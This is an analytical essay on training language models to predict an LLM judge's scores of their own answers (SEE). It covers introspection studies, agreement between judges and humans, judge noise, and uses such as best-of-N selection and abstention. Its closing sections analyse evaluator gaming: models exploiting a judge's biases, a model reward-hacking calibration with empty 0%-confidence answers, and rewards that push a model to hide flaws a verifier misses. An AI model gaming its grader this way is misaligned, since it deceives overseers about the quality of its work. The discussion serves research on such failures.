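A second calculation would measure discrimination directly by checking, for each prompt and attribute, whether the self-scores rank the eight sampled answers in the same order as the judge does. Because all eight answers share the same prompt, a model could not do well just by knowing the judge's averages or recognising a hard question. SEE already stores the numbers needed. Its first training step produces up to 128 usable rollouts from the untrained model, and the later steps would show whether the ranking improved.

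It would also help to have the untrained and trained models grade the same answers. For example, the trained model could fill in the score block after the untrained model's claim that the AK-47 is a bullpup. If it still wrote 8 for correctness, the better agreement in that case came from the better answer. Swapping good and bad answers to the same prompt would show whether the scores depend on the answer. A model that has learned only typical scores, or that judges only the difficulty of the prompt, would write the same scores after both.

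The examples in the prompt need a similar check. The untrained model gave identical score blocks in the two published cases, and it may have copied them from those examples. Changing the digits in the examples would show how far the model's self-scores follow them. Yue and colleagues left such examples out when they tested base models, because the examples might affect the reasoning they wanted to measure.

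None of this would detect an ability that the model has but doesn't express. To look for one, researchers could train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the judge's scores from the untrained model's internal activations at the end of an answer. If the probe ranked answers much better than the model's written self-scores did, the model had the information but wasn't using it, which would be good evidence that training elicits an existing ability. But the probe also learns from the judge's scores, so it would have to beat a constant predictor and a probe that sees only simple features such as the answer's length.

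### Does a model know its own answers better than another model does?

The last comparison is to train a second model on the same answers and grades and see whether it predicts the grades equally well. This tests whether a model has information about its own answer that isn't in the text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses this as its criterion for introspection, requiring a model to report on itself more accurately than another model can with the same outside information. Training could elicit an existing ability even without such information, because Qwen could have learned in pretraining to assess anyone's answers, including its own.

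Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison, but researchers have run it on related tasks, with conflicting results.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict features of their own answers to a prompt, such as the second character or whether the answer would favour short-term gains. They fine-tuned one model on its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

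Binder and colleagues compared these results with a baseline that always predicts the most common answer, and counted a model as failing if it didn't beat that baseline. Before fine-tuning, their models did about as well as the baseline. After fine-tuning, they still couldn't beat it on properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review or the length of a response. The advantage of predicting oneself also disappeared for whether a model would change its answer under pressure from the user. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

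Even where a self-advantage exists, it may only reflect similarity between models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared 21 open models' statements about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. If a model could introspect, its statements should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start, but the study found no such advantage. The more alike two models were, the better one's statements matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing further.

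*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the two results together to mean that a model predicts its own behavior better than other models do because it uses the same learned abstractions to predict as to answer, but that this doesn't show it observes its own processing.

In the study closest to grade prediction, *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. When the predictor could read the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models' correctness. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers. When the predictor saw only the question, the two did about equally well. For example, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted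 Llama's with 78.2%.

A record of which questions language models tend to get wrong was more useful for prediction than being the model in question. A small model trained on the results of eight models was about two percentage points more accurate than versions of it trained on each model's results separately.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with models closer in size to Zhang and colleagues'. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each trained on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. In both cases, the other model's predictions were as good as the model's own. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that read a record of their own past behaviour predicted their later behaviour with an average correlation of 0.19, while an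 outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same record.

Two studies find a modest self-advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models explain their answers and tested how well the explanations helped other models predict the explaining model's behaviour. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

The other study, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), may explain some of the conflict. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the model's activations on that question. Probes trained on another model's activations usually did about as well. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that could predict one model's success could often predict the other's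 too. When the probes were tested only on questions where just one model was right, those using the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none in maths.

So for self-scores, a second model of similar ability would probably predict Qwen's grades about as well as Qwen does, and a stronger one would probably do better, because the judge grades only the text, which the second model can also read. Qwen's best chance of an advantage is probably on correctness, when an answer contains a fact that it either remembered or guessed. If it made up the year a bridge opened, its activations might differ from those of a model recalling the year, even though a reader would see the same sentence.

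## Do the predictions track quality or one judge's habits?

SEE trains a model on the scores of a single judge, GPT-5.4, so the model may learn to recognise a good answer, or it may learn how GPT-5.4 tends to score. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues had two other judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, grade the same answers. The researchers conclude that the model has "a transferable notion of quality rather than a single judge's preference".

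### Two judges that took no part in training

Each cell of the table gives Qwen's agreement scores in the order base model, Adapted RLCR, SEE.

| | GPT-5.4 (training judge) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632, 0.675, 0.731 | 0.585, 0.621, 0.670 | 0.651, 0.670, 0.709 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.702, 0.716, 0.746 | 0.609, 0.645, 0.704 | 0.650, 0.655, 0.690 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.517, 0.547, 0.609 | 0.443, 0.497, 0.551 | 0.522, 0.556, 0.612 |
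| WildBench | 0.504, 0.541, 0.609 | 0.430, 0.500, 0.564 | 0.524, 0.560, 0.620 |

SEE comes first and the base model last in every cell. The same order holds for answer quality, and for both measures with Llama. The one exception in the held-out results came when Gemini judged Llama's answers on Arena-Hard. Adapted RLCR beat the base model 55.7% of the time, and SEE beat it 55.2% of the time.

SEE seems to have learned some of GPT-5.4's grading habits on HelpSteer2, the source of its training prompts. There, Qwen's agreement score falls from 0.731 with GPT-5.4 to 0.670 with Claude and 0.709 with Gemini. Its improvement over the base model shrinks from 0.099 with GPT-5.4 to 0.085 with Claude and 0.058 with Gemini. On the other three benchmarks, the training judge has little or no such advantage. SEE's improvement is larger under Claude than under GPT-5.4 on all three, and nearly as large under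 Gemini.

Answer quality follows the same pattern. On HelpSteer2, SEE raised quality scores by 0.060 with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but only by 0.024 with Claude and 0.036 with Gemini. On the other benchmarks, scores barely rose with GPT-5.4 (0.004 to 0.007) and rose slightly more with the held-out judges (0.015 to 0.027). So the trained model isn't just writing answers that fit GPT-5.4's grading habits.

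This is decent evidence that SEE taught the model more than the quirks of a single judge. It is weaker evidence that the model learned a notion of quality, because a model that had learned only typical scores would probably pass the test too. If all three judges tend to score coherence high and complexity low, GPT-5.4's average scores are also reasonable guesses at Claude's and Gemini's scores.

Learning to score more strictly could also help. On the three quality attributes, Claude gave the untrained Qwen's AlpacaEval answers an average of about 5.7 points, while GPT-5.4 gave them 7.1 and Gemini 7.5. If training lowered all of the model's self-scores, they would move closer to Claude's even if the model had become no better at telling its better answers from its worse ones. That may be why the improvement is often largest under Claude. Because Claude's and Gemini's averages are 1.7 points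 apart, no single set of self-scores could be within 0.8 points of both judges on average.

Zhang and colleagues have both GPT-5.4's and Claude's scores but don't report how well they agree, which makes SEE's agreement score of 0.704 with Claude on AlpacaEval hard to interpret. If GPT-5.4's own scores predicted Claude's with an agreement score of 0.72, SEE's result would be about as good as anyone could expect from a model trained on GPT-5.4's scores. If the figure were 0.90, SEE's self-scores would be missing much of what the two judges share.

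### Biases that judges share

A second judge is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose all three judges give an extra point to long answers with a confident tone. A model trained on GPT-5.4's grades might learn to write such answers and to predict the extra point. Its scores, and the agreement between its predictions and those scores, would then rise under every judge, though readers might see no improvement.

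*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a bias of this kind in essay grading, though in strictness rather than style. The study is a preprint by an independent researcher, who fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Eleven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded 1,400 English essays from four sets. Two trained people had also graded each essay. Every model was harsher than the people on every set. Averaged over the sets, the models' scores were lower than the people's by 12% to 31% of the scale, which would be about one to three points on a scale from 0 to 9. The two human raters differed from each other by about 1% of the scale.

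A model trained to predict one of these judges' grades would have looked fairly accurate when checked against the other judges' grades, but all the judges would have differed from the human graders in the same direction. On two of the four sets, all 11 judges were also harsher on good essays than on weak ones, so the judges partly shared how their error varied with quality.

These results may not carry over to chat answers, because a judge's strictness depends on the task. On a separate set of 977 Portuguese essays, Claude Opus 4.6 was the third harshest of 12 judges. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, it was the most lenient of three. It passed 68.1% of tasks on average, compared with 61.2% for GPT-5.5 on identical responses. Opus 4.6 also scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.5 scored it 3.6 points below. So judges don't share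 every bias, and the held-out test filters out some of them, but it can't show which ones remain.

Another possible shared habit comes from the format. GPT-5.4 gives all five attribute scores in one reply, so a general impression of the answer could influence all of them. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation that remained between a judge's scores for different qualities after accounting for the essay's overall standard. For the cheaper judges, asking about each quality in a separate request cut this correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. (People do it too. On the two essay sets that allowed a direct comparison, no judge had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.)

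### A judge that disagrees with itself

If a judge's score for the same answer varies, no self-score can match it every time. Suppose GPT-5.4 graded one answer's helpfulness ten times and gave it a 7 six times, a 6 twice and an 8 twice. The best self-score is 7, which is off by one point four times out of ten, for an average error of 0.4 points. If all five attributes varied this much independently, the best possible self-scores would get an agreement score of about 0.91 instead of 1.

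Zhang and colleagues don't report how much GPT-5.4's scores vary, so it's unclear how much of SEE's remaining error is unavoidable. The trained Qwen's predictions are off by at least 1.3 points on average on HelpSteer2, so noise of the size in the example would explain less than half of that error.

The closest measurement of GPT-5.4's consistency as a grader comes from *ReFigBench* (2026), which had it grade 10,000 reconstructed scientific figures three times. Each system's average score changed by at most 0.4 points, and the ranking of the systems barely changed. But averages over many items can stay stable while individual scores vary, and SEE depends on the individual scores.

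Other measurements of repeat consistency range from near perfect to poor, depending largely on what the judge has to decide:

- *SWE Atlas* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 check 30 answers about code against lists of narrow criteria, five times over. The runs agreed almost completely, with a kappa of 0.983.
- In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.
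- Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The answers were close in quality by design, and both judges are old by now.

How consistently a model grades also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it samples words. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the same written answers repeatedly. Its kappa was 0.985 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1. A trainer can therefore remove much of the noise by lowering the temperature or averaging several scores.

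Neither remedy makes the judge more accurate. In the same experiment, the most self-consistent judges weren't the ones that agreed most with human graders.

Sunkavalli's data show roughly how large this noise is compared with the differences between judges. Twelve judges each scored the 977 Portuguese essays three times, at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows where the variation in their scores came from.

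| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between topics | 60.2% |
| How strict each judge was overall | 16.7% |
| Each judge's particular view of an essay or topic | 15.3% |
| The same judge scoring the same essay again | 7.8% |

Switching judges affected scores about four times as much as asking the same judge again. Repeated scores from the same judge had a standard deviation of about 43 points on a scale of 1,000, or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 9. For nine of the 12 judges, at least 80% of the variation in single scores was repeatable. The correlation between any prediction and a single score can't exceed the square root of that share, so a share of 80% limits the correlation to 0.89. If GPT-5.4's scores are similarly repeatable, their noise leaves plenty of room for self-scores to improve.

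### How well do judges match people?

Human ratings have some influence on SEE's target because GPT-5.4 is given human-scored reference responses for some prompts. HelpSteer2, which supplied all the training prompts, has such responses. The other three benchmarks don't come with HelpSteer2 ratings, so GPT-5.4 presumably grades their answers without human-scored references.

The references show GPT-5.4 how people scored other answers, but not how they would score Qwen's. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how well the judge's scores match human ratings, even with the references. One could test this easily with HelpSteer2 by hiding the human scores for one response, having GPT-5.4 grade it with another response as the reference, and comparing its scores with the hidden ones.

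In other studies, judges agree with people most closely on narrow questions. *SWE Atlas* also compared judges with people on 200 criteria for coding tasks, and found a kappa of 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.84 for GPT-5. Judges match people less often on broader verdicts. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite decided whether a model's work was at least as good as the work it was compared with, and experts agreed with 23 of its 32 decisions (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is also one of the two judges that Zhang and colleagues held out, though it graded a different kind of work in *Joules-to-GDP*.

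Scores on a scale are harder still. Subasic and colleagues reported a median rank correlation of 0.494 with human ratings, even though two of their four judges were the large models GPT-5 and Kimi K3. In Sunkavalli's English essays, the best judge's correlation with one human rater was between 0.51 and 0.69, depending on the set, while the correlation between that rater and the other human rater was between 0.62 and 0.77. So part of the shortfall comes from disagreement between the human raters.

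A rubric, a written list of specific criteria, can bring a judge closer to human raters. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) tested this on search results in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. Their judge, a large Qwen model, read documents in groups of ten and scored each for relevance to the query. Comparisons within these groups gave a detailed ranking for each query, but scores weren't comparable across queries. The judge therefore also answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, ranging from whether it was on the right topic to whether it treated the topic in depth. Because the questions were the same for every query, a statistical model could use the answers to put all the rankings on one scale.

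The researchers then paid 46 people with degrees in the relevant subjects to grade 2,268 of the documents, without telling them the judge's scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795 once the scores for all queries were on the same scale. For individual documents, the calibrated score tracked the average human grade about as well as a second panel's grades did (0.792 against 0.773).

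That is a closer match than Subasic and colleagues or Sunkavalli found for scores on a scale, but it comes from a favourable setting. Relevance to a query is narrower than the helpfulness of an answer, and the annotators answered questions designed to resemble the judge's rubric. The result suggests that GPT-5.4's scores might match human ratings better if its instructions broke each attribute into specific questions, because the current one-line definitions leave a lot to interpretation.

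### When people disagree

Even in the search study, two annotators were two or more steps apart on the five-step scale 22% of the time. The HelpSteer2 annotators agreed well on helpfulness but much less on coherence and complexity. A single target score hides such differences. Suppose half of readers would give a poem an 8 and half a 3, and the judge gives it a 6. If the model gives itself a 6, it predicts the judge's score exactly, but no reader would have given that score. The model would also give itself a 6 for a plain, competent email that everyone rates a 6.

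Having the same judge score the poem repeatedly wouldn't reveal the difference, because the variation in its scores doesn't measure how much people disagree. A judge at temperature 0 may give the poem a 6 every time, even if readers disagree about it.

In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) tried to predict each person's rating instead of an average. Three people from a pool of 24 professional annotators rated each of 250 artificial technical support conversations on nine questions, including how satisfied the user would be on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5, a far weaker judge than current models, answered the same questions with a probability for each possible response. A small neural network then used those probabilities to predict a particular annotator's rating, with some weights shared by all annotators and others specific to that person.

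| Prediction of each annotator's satisfaction rating | Typical error (root mean square) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The average rating every time | 0.82 | none |
| GPT-3.5's own satisfaction rating | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| The same, adjusted to each annotator | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| All nine questions, adjusted to each annotator | 0.40 | 0.40 |

GPT-3.5's direct rating did worse than a constant prediction. Using the other eight questions halved the error, which is a strong argument for asking a judge about specifics.

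But the last row can't be right as it stands. If ratings have a spread of 0.82, predictions with an error of 0.40 must have a correlation of at least 0.87 with them. Hashemi and colleagues don't describe calculating the correlation separately for each annotator, but if they did, and if most of the variation came from some annotators being more generous than others, the two figures would be consistent.

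Their other results do point to large differences between annotators. On 223 conversations with real users, removing the weights for individual annotators raised the error from 0.42 to 0.60 and lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.20. They also gave the network other people's ratings of the same artificial conversation, but no information about the annotator whose rating it had to predict. The error was then 0.49, compared with 0.40 when the network had GPT-3.5's answers and that annotator's habits, so knowing who was rating helped more than knowing how others had rated the conversation.

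A model could learn to forecast this spread if its target were the share of readers who give each score, rather than a single digit. For the poem, it would put half its probability on 3 and half on 8. Training it would take several human ratings per answer, and SEE's judge supplies only one rating per answer.

### Is the judge's score worth predicting for its own sake?

Zhang and colleagues make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a model that can predict its judge could do without some calls to the judge. The second is that SEE's self-scores reflect a general notion of quality.

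If the goal is to save judge calls, GPT-5.4's score is the right target even if people disagree with it. A team that already sorts answers by that score would want to know it in advance. For this purpose, the relevant result is the agreement with GPT-5.4, not with the held-out judges. *ComplexIF* similarly treats a score as meaningful only relative to the judge that gave it. Defining the target this way also lets anyone check a prediction by calling the judge.

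It also requires the judge to stay the same. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, scores for the same Portuguese essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000, equivalent to 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 9. Another judge, Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study. Rewording the instructions for the English essays changed which judges were the strictest. "GPT-5.4's score" therefore means the score from one version of GPT-5.4 with one prompt. If either changed, someone would have to retrain the predicting model or at least correct its scale.

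The alternative position is that a judge's score matters only as far as it approximates human judgement, because judges substitute for human raters and a user who sees a self-score of 8 will take it to mean the answer is good. On this view, a model that perfectly predicts a biased judge's scores has learned the judge's bias.

How well self-scores track human ratings depends on how well they track the judge's scores and how well the judge's scores track human ratings. Suppose the first correlation is 0.7 and the second is 0.5. If the self-scores contain no information about human opinion beyond what is in the judge's scores, their correlation with human ratings is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. It could be somewhat higher, since a good prediction leaves out the random part of a single judge score. With these numbers, improving the judge would help more than improving the predictions. Raising the second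 correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the correlation between self-scores and human ratings to 0.56, while perfect predictions of the existing judge would raise it only to 0.5.

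## What can self-scores be used for, and what could go wrong?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model trained with SEE could choose the best of its own drafts, decline to answer when it expects a low grade, or pass a hard prompt to a stronger model. They don't test any of these uses, but call testing them "a natural next step". A model could also use self-scores to decide when to revise an answer.

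These uses need different things from the self-scores, and a high agreement score guarantees none of them.

| Use | What the self-scores have to get right |
|---|---|
| Choosing among drafts | The order of several answers to one prompt |
| Declining to answer | The order of answers to different prompts, and their actual level if the cut-off is a particular grade |
| Passing a prompt on | How much better the stronger model's answer would be |
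| Revising | Whether an answer is good enough to stop, and whether a revision improved it |

### Choosing among drafts

Suppose a model writes four drafts for an easy prompt and four for a hard one. The judge scores the easy drafts 9, 8, 8 and 7, and the hard drafts 5, 4, 4 and 3. The table compares two possible sets of self-scores. The first gives every easy draft an 8 and every hard draft a 4. The second ranks all the drafts correctly, but each score is two points too low.

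| | 8 for easy drafts, 4 for hard ones | Right order, two points low |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with judge scores | 0.94 | 1 |
| Average grade of the chosen drafts | 6 | 7 |

Choosing at random would also give an average of 6, so the self-scores with much better agreement are useless for choosing. They would help the model decide which prompts to decline, though. If it refused the hard prompt, the average grade of its remaining answers would rise from 6 to 8.

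*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found the same problem with an external judge. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Its scores correlated with the dataset's reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer with the highest score achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores came from differences between prompts, which don't help with choosing an answer.

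Ties were another problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the numbers available from 0 to 100, and two thirds of the pairs of similar answers tied. A self-score has only ten levels, although averaging the three quality attributes allows 28. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% of pairs to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 61%. Some of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which makes both percentages look better. A model trained with SEE can't make such comparisons when it scores each draft separately. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) instead trained a small model to choose among candidate solutions, and the model consistently beat majority voting in maths and code.

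Damani and colleagues tested two ways of using stated confidence to choose among answers from their RLCR model. One picks the answer with the highest confidence. The other takes a vote weighted by confidence. Suppose three answers give 1932 as the year a bridge opened, each with 40% confidence, and a fourth gives 1937 with 90% confidence. The first method picks 1937. The weighted vote picks 1932, because the three confidences add up to 1.2, which is more than 0.9. Averaged over seven datasets, the weighted vote was more accurate than either a plain majority vote or picking the answer with the highest confidence.

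The weighted vote only works when answers can match, so it can't be used for essays or poems. A model choosing among its essays would have to pick the one with the highest self-score, which was the less accurate method in these tests.

Damani and colleagues also found that confidence varied more between different solutions to a question than between repeated assessments of a single solution, so it did depend on the solution. Averaging the repeated assessments improved the Brier score only modestly. If self-scores behave similarly, having the model score a draft several times won't help much.

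The best evidence that a model can rank its own attempts still comes from Shao and colleagues. The proofs that DeepSeekMath-V2 rated highest among 32 attempts got much better grades than its average proof. Each grade was the majority verdict of 32 analyses by the verifier. This result may not extend to essays, because an essay can be dull without containing the kind of specific flaw that a model can find in a proof.

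Tests on open-ended writing haven't covered this use. *ModeX* (2026), for example, tests its selection method on tasks that include news summaries. It compares the method with a language-model judge, reward models and measures based on token probabilities, but not with a model trained to predict its own grade.

### Why the highest self-score is usually too high

When a model scores several of its own drafts, the highest score is likely to be an overestimate, even if its self-scores are right on average. The top draft usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the model overrated it.

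Suppose the drafts for a prompt get grades that average 5, with a standard deviation $\sigma_g$ of 1 point. Each self-score equals the grade plus a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation $\sigma_e$, also 1 point. If both follow a bell curve, the winning self-score is too high by an average of

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2}}\;m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.03 for 4 drafts, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. The table ignores rounding to whole numbers.

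| Drafts | Winner's self-score | Winner's actual grade | Grade of the best draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 6.46 | 5.73 | 6.03 |
| 16 | 7.50 | 6.25 | 6.77 |
| 64 | 8.31 | 6.66 | 7.34 |

The self-score exceeds the grade by about 0.7 points with 4 drafts and by about 1.7 with 64. Writing more drafts still improves the answer, but the self-score rises twice as fast as the grade.

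The model gets 71% of the possible improvement no matter how many drafts it writes. Under these assumptions, that share equals the correlation between self-scores and grades among drafts for the same prompt. Landesberg's results come fairly close to this rule, with a correlation of 0.27 and a share of 21%.

In this example, moving each self-score halfway towards the average for that prompt's drafts would remove the overestimate without changing which draft has the highest self-score. But a correction fitted to all prompts together might move the scores too little, because self-scores can track the difficulty of prompts much better than the quality of individual drafts.

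More drafts can also make the chosen answer worse if the model overrates drafts with a rare kind of mistake. Suppose 1 draft in 50 contains a persuasive mistake, and the model scores these drafts 9 while the judge scores them 2. If no other draft gets a self-score above 8, the model picks a bad draft 8% of the time with 4 drafts, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. The average prediction error over all drafts would hardly reveal this, because 98% of them are unaffected.

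### Declining to answer

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, tested self-scores separately for choosing among answers and for declining to answer. Google's PaLM-2 wrote four answers to each of 817 questions about common misconceptions. In one method, the researchers listed all four as a multiple-choice question and asked the model to pick the correct one. In another, they showed it one answer at a time, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. They also combined the two methods by picking an answer with the multiple-choice question, scoring it with the yes-or-no question, and lowering the score based on the probability of "None of the above".

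The table shows how often the chosen answer was good, and how well its score separated good answers from bad ones across questions (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance). The last two columns give the same measures for summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts. The likelihood row scores each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens instead of by self-assessment.

| Method | Questions: good answer chosen | AUROC | Summaries: good answer chosen | AUROC |
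|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 53% | 0.50 | 69% | 0.53 |
| Multiple choice | 58% | 0.53 | 70% | 0.47 |
| Yes or no | 59% | 0.74 | 69% | 0.52 |
| Combined | 58% | 0.75 | 71% | 0.52 |

Ren and colleagues found that multiple choice was about as good as the yes-or-no method for choosing an answer but nearly useless for deciding which questions to decline. They explain that each answer's score depends on the other options. If two of the four answers are right, they split the probability and both get low scores. If all four are wrong, one of them still gets the highest score. Adding "None of the above" and using its probability as a measure of doubt raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.73.

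The summaries are closer to SEE's open-ended prompts, and no method was much better than chance at identifying bad ones. This may be partly because the summaries were judged by a reward model that predicted human ratings correctly only 71% of the time. PaLM-2 is also several generations old, and Ren and colleagues didn't train it for this task. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that success on factual questions carries over to open-ended writing.

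A developer could also train a model to decline questions without having it give a score. Damani and colleagues tried this with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so declining has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below 50%. When they told the trained model to answer everything and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They argue that this reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above the cut-off. With a self-score, users can choose their own cut-off and change it later.

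### Passing prompts to a stronger model

A low self-score shows that an answer is probably poor, but not that a stronger model would do better. Suppose a small model correctly predicts that it will score 4 on one prompt and 6 on another. The first prompt is so vague that the stronger model would score only 4.5, while on the second it would score 9. If there is money for only one call to the stronger model, choosing the prompt with the lower self-score gains half a point, whereas choosing the other would gain three.

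The system therefore also needs to estimate the stronger model's grade. The two predictions must be on the same scale, which could be done by training both on the same judge's scores. If calls to the stronger model cost money, the predictions' absolute values also matter. Suppose the stronger model usually gets a 7 on a certain kind of prompt, and a call is worth making only for a gain of at least two points. The small model should then hand over prompts where it expects a 5 or less. If its self-scores were two points too high, it would keep many of these prompts.

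Self-scores also come late for this purpose, because the small model has to write a complete answer before scoring it. A predictor that reads only the prompt would save that time but couldn't catch a mistake in the answer.

### Deciding when to revise

A model can use a self-score to decide whether to keep working, but the score doesn't identify what to fix. DeepSeekMath-V2 also uses its written analysis of each proof when it revises. Shao and colleagues say this helps when a problem is too hard to solve within the model's limit of 128,000 tokens per attempt. The model often recognises that its proof is incomplete but has no tokens left to repair it. A new attempt then starts with the old proof and a list of its flaws.

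These revisions raised the average grade, but the model stops revising as soon as it gives itself a perfect grade. This favours overestimates, because each attempt is another chance to pass a bad proof by mistake. If a model can't solve a problem and has a 10% chance of approving each flawed proof, it has a 57% chance of approving one within the limit of eight attempts.

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues checked each proof many more times. The model first wrote 64 proofs per problem and analysed each one 64 times. The researchers kept the 64 proofs with the highest average grades and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported flaws. The model then wrote a new proof from each pair. They repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds.

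Averaging 64 grades reduces the random error that makes the highest score misleading. Requiring an answer to pass all 64 checks is also very strict, because a flaw that each check misses 90% of the time has only about a 0.1% chance of getting past all of them if the checks are independent. But the checks come from the same model, so a flaw it never detects will pass every time.

Mathematicians graded the resulting proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own grading. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs.

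Revision can also make an answer worse. *Reward Engine* (2026) compared always delivering the revision with choosing among candidates on open-ended office and tool-use tasks, using a fixed reward, not self-scores, to choose. Choosing by reward gave an average score 2.03 points higher on one benchmark and 1.16 points higher on the other, where the uncertainty interval included zero. Always delivering the revision gave more consistent results.

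The reward and the benchmark's own grader agreed on how to order about 81% of candidate pairs on one benchmark and 82% on the other. However, only reversed pairs count as disagreement, so a reward that gave every candidate the same score would get 100%.

### Pleasing the judge without doing better work

Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could help a model anticipate automated oversight and so support "evaluator gaming". A model that can predict a judge's scores has learned something about what raises them, which may include the judge's mistakes. If the judge gives extra credit for a confident tone, a model that picks the draft with the highest predicted grade will tend to pick confident drafts, without further training or calls to the judge. The grades will go up even if the answers get no better, and the agreement score won't show the problem.

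Zhang and colleagues report no such behaviour in their models. Any reinforcement learning on a judge's scores rewards whatever the judge scores highly, so the risk exists even without self-scores. It is unclear how much an explicit prediction adds to it. Shao and colleagues see the prediction as a benefit, because a model that has learned its reward function can pursue it "through deliberate reasoning rather than blind trial-and-error". This helps when the grader is right, but it also makes the grader's mistakes easier to exploit.

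In an extreme case from Damani and colleagues, a model learned to assess itself accurately by giving useless answers. It already answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly when they trained it further with a reward for accurate confidence alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero and its Brier score was perfect. When they applied the training only to the written analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62%. The ECE was a respectable 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, so the confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

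One possible defence is to rotate judges during training. Suppose an honest answer gets a 6 from each of three judges, while a misleading one gets a 9 from the judge it fools and a 2 from the other two. The misleading answer would win if the judge it fools were the only one used, but it loses under rotation because it averages 4.3 across the three. Rotation doesn't help with biases that all the judges share, and it makes grades harder to predict unless the model knows which judge it will face. Zhang and colleagues trained with a single judge, so their results don't show how well rotation would work.

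Another defence is to reward a model for admitting flaws accurately, as Shao and colleagues do and OpenAI does with confessions. But this works only if the grader detects the flaw. If DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier mistakenly gives a worthless proof full marks, the model gets a reward of 1.00 for agreeing and at most 0.76 for correctly scoring the proof 0. The reward then encourages the model to hide the flaws that the verifier misses.

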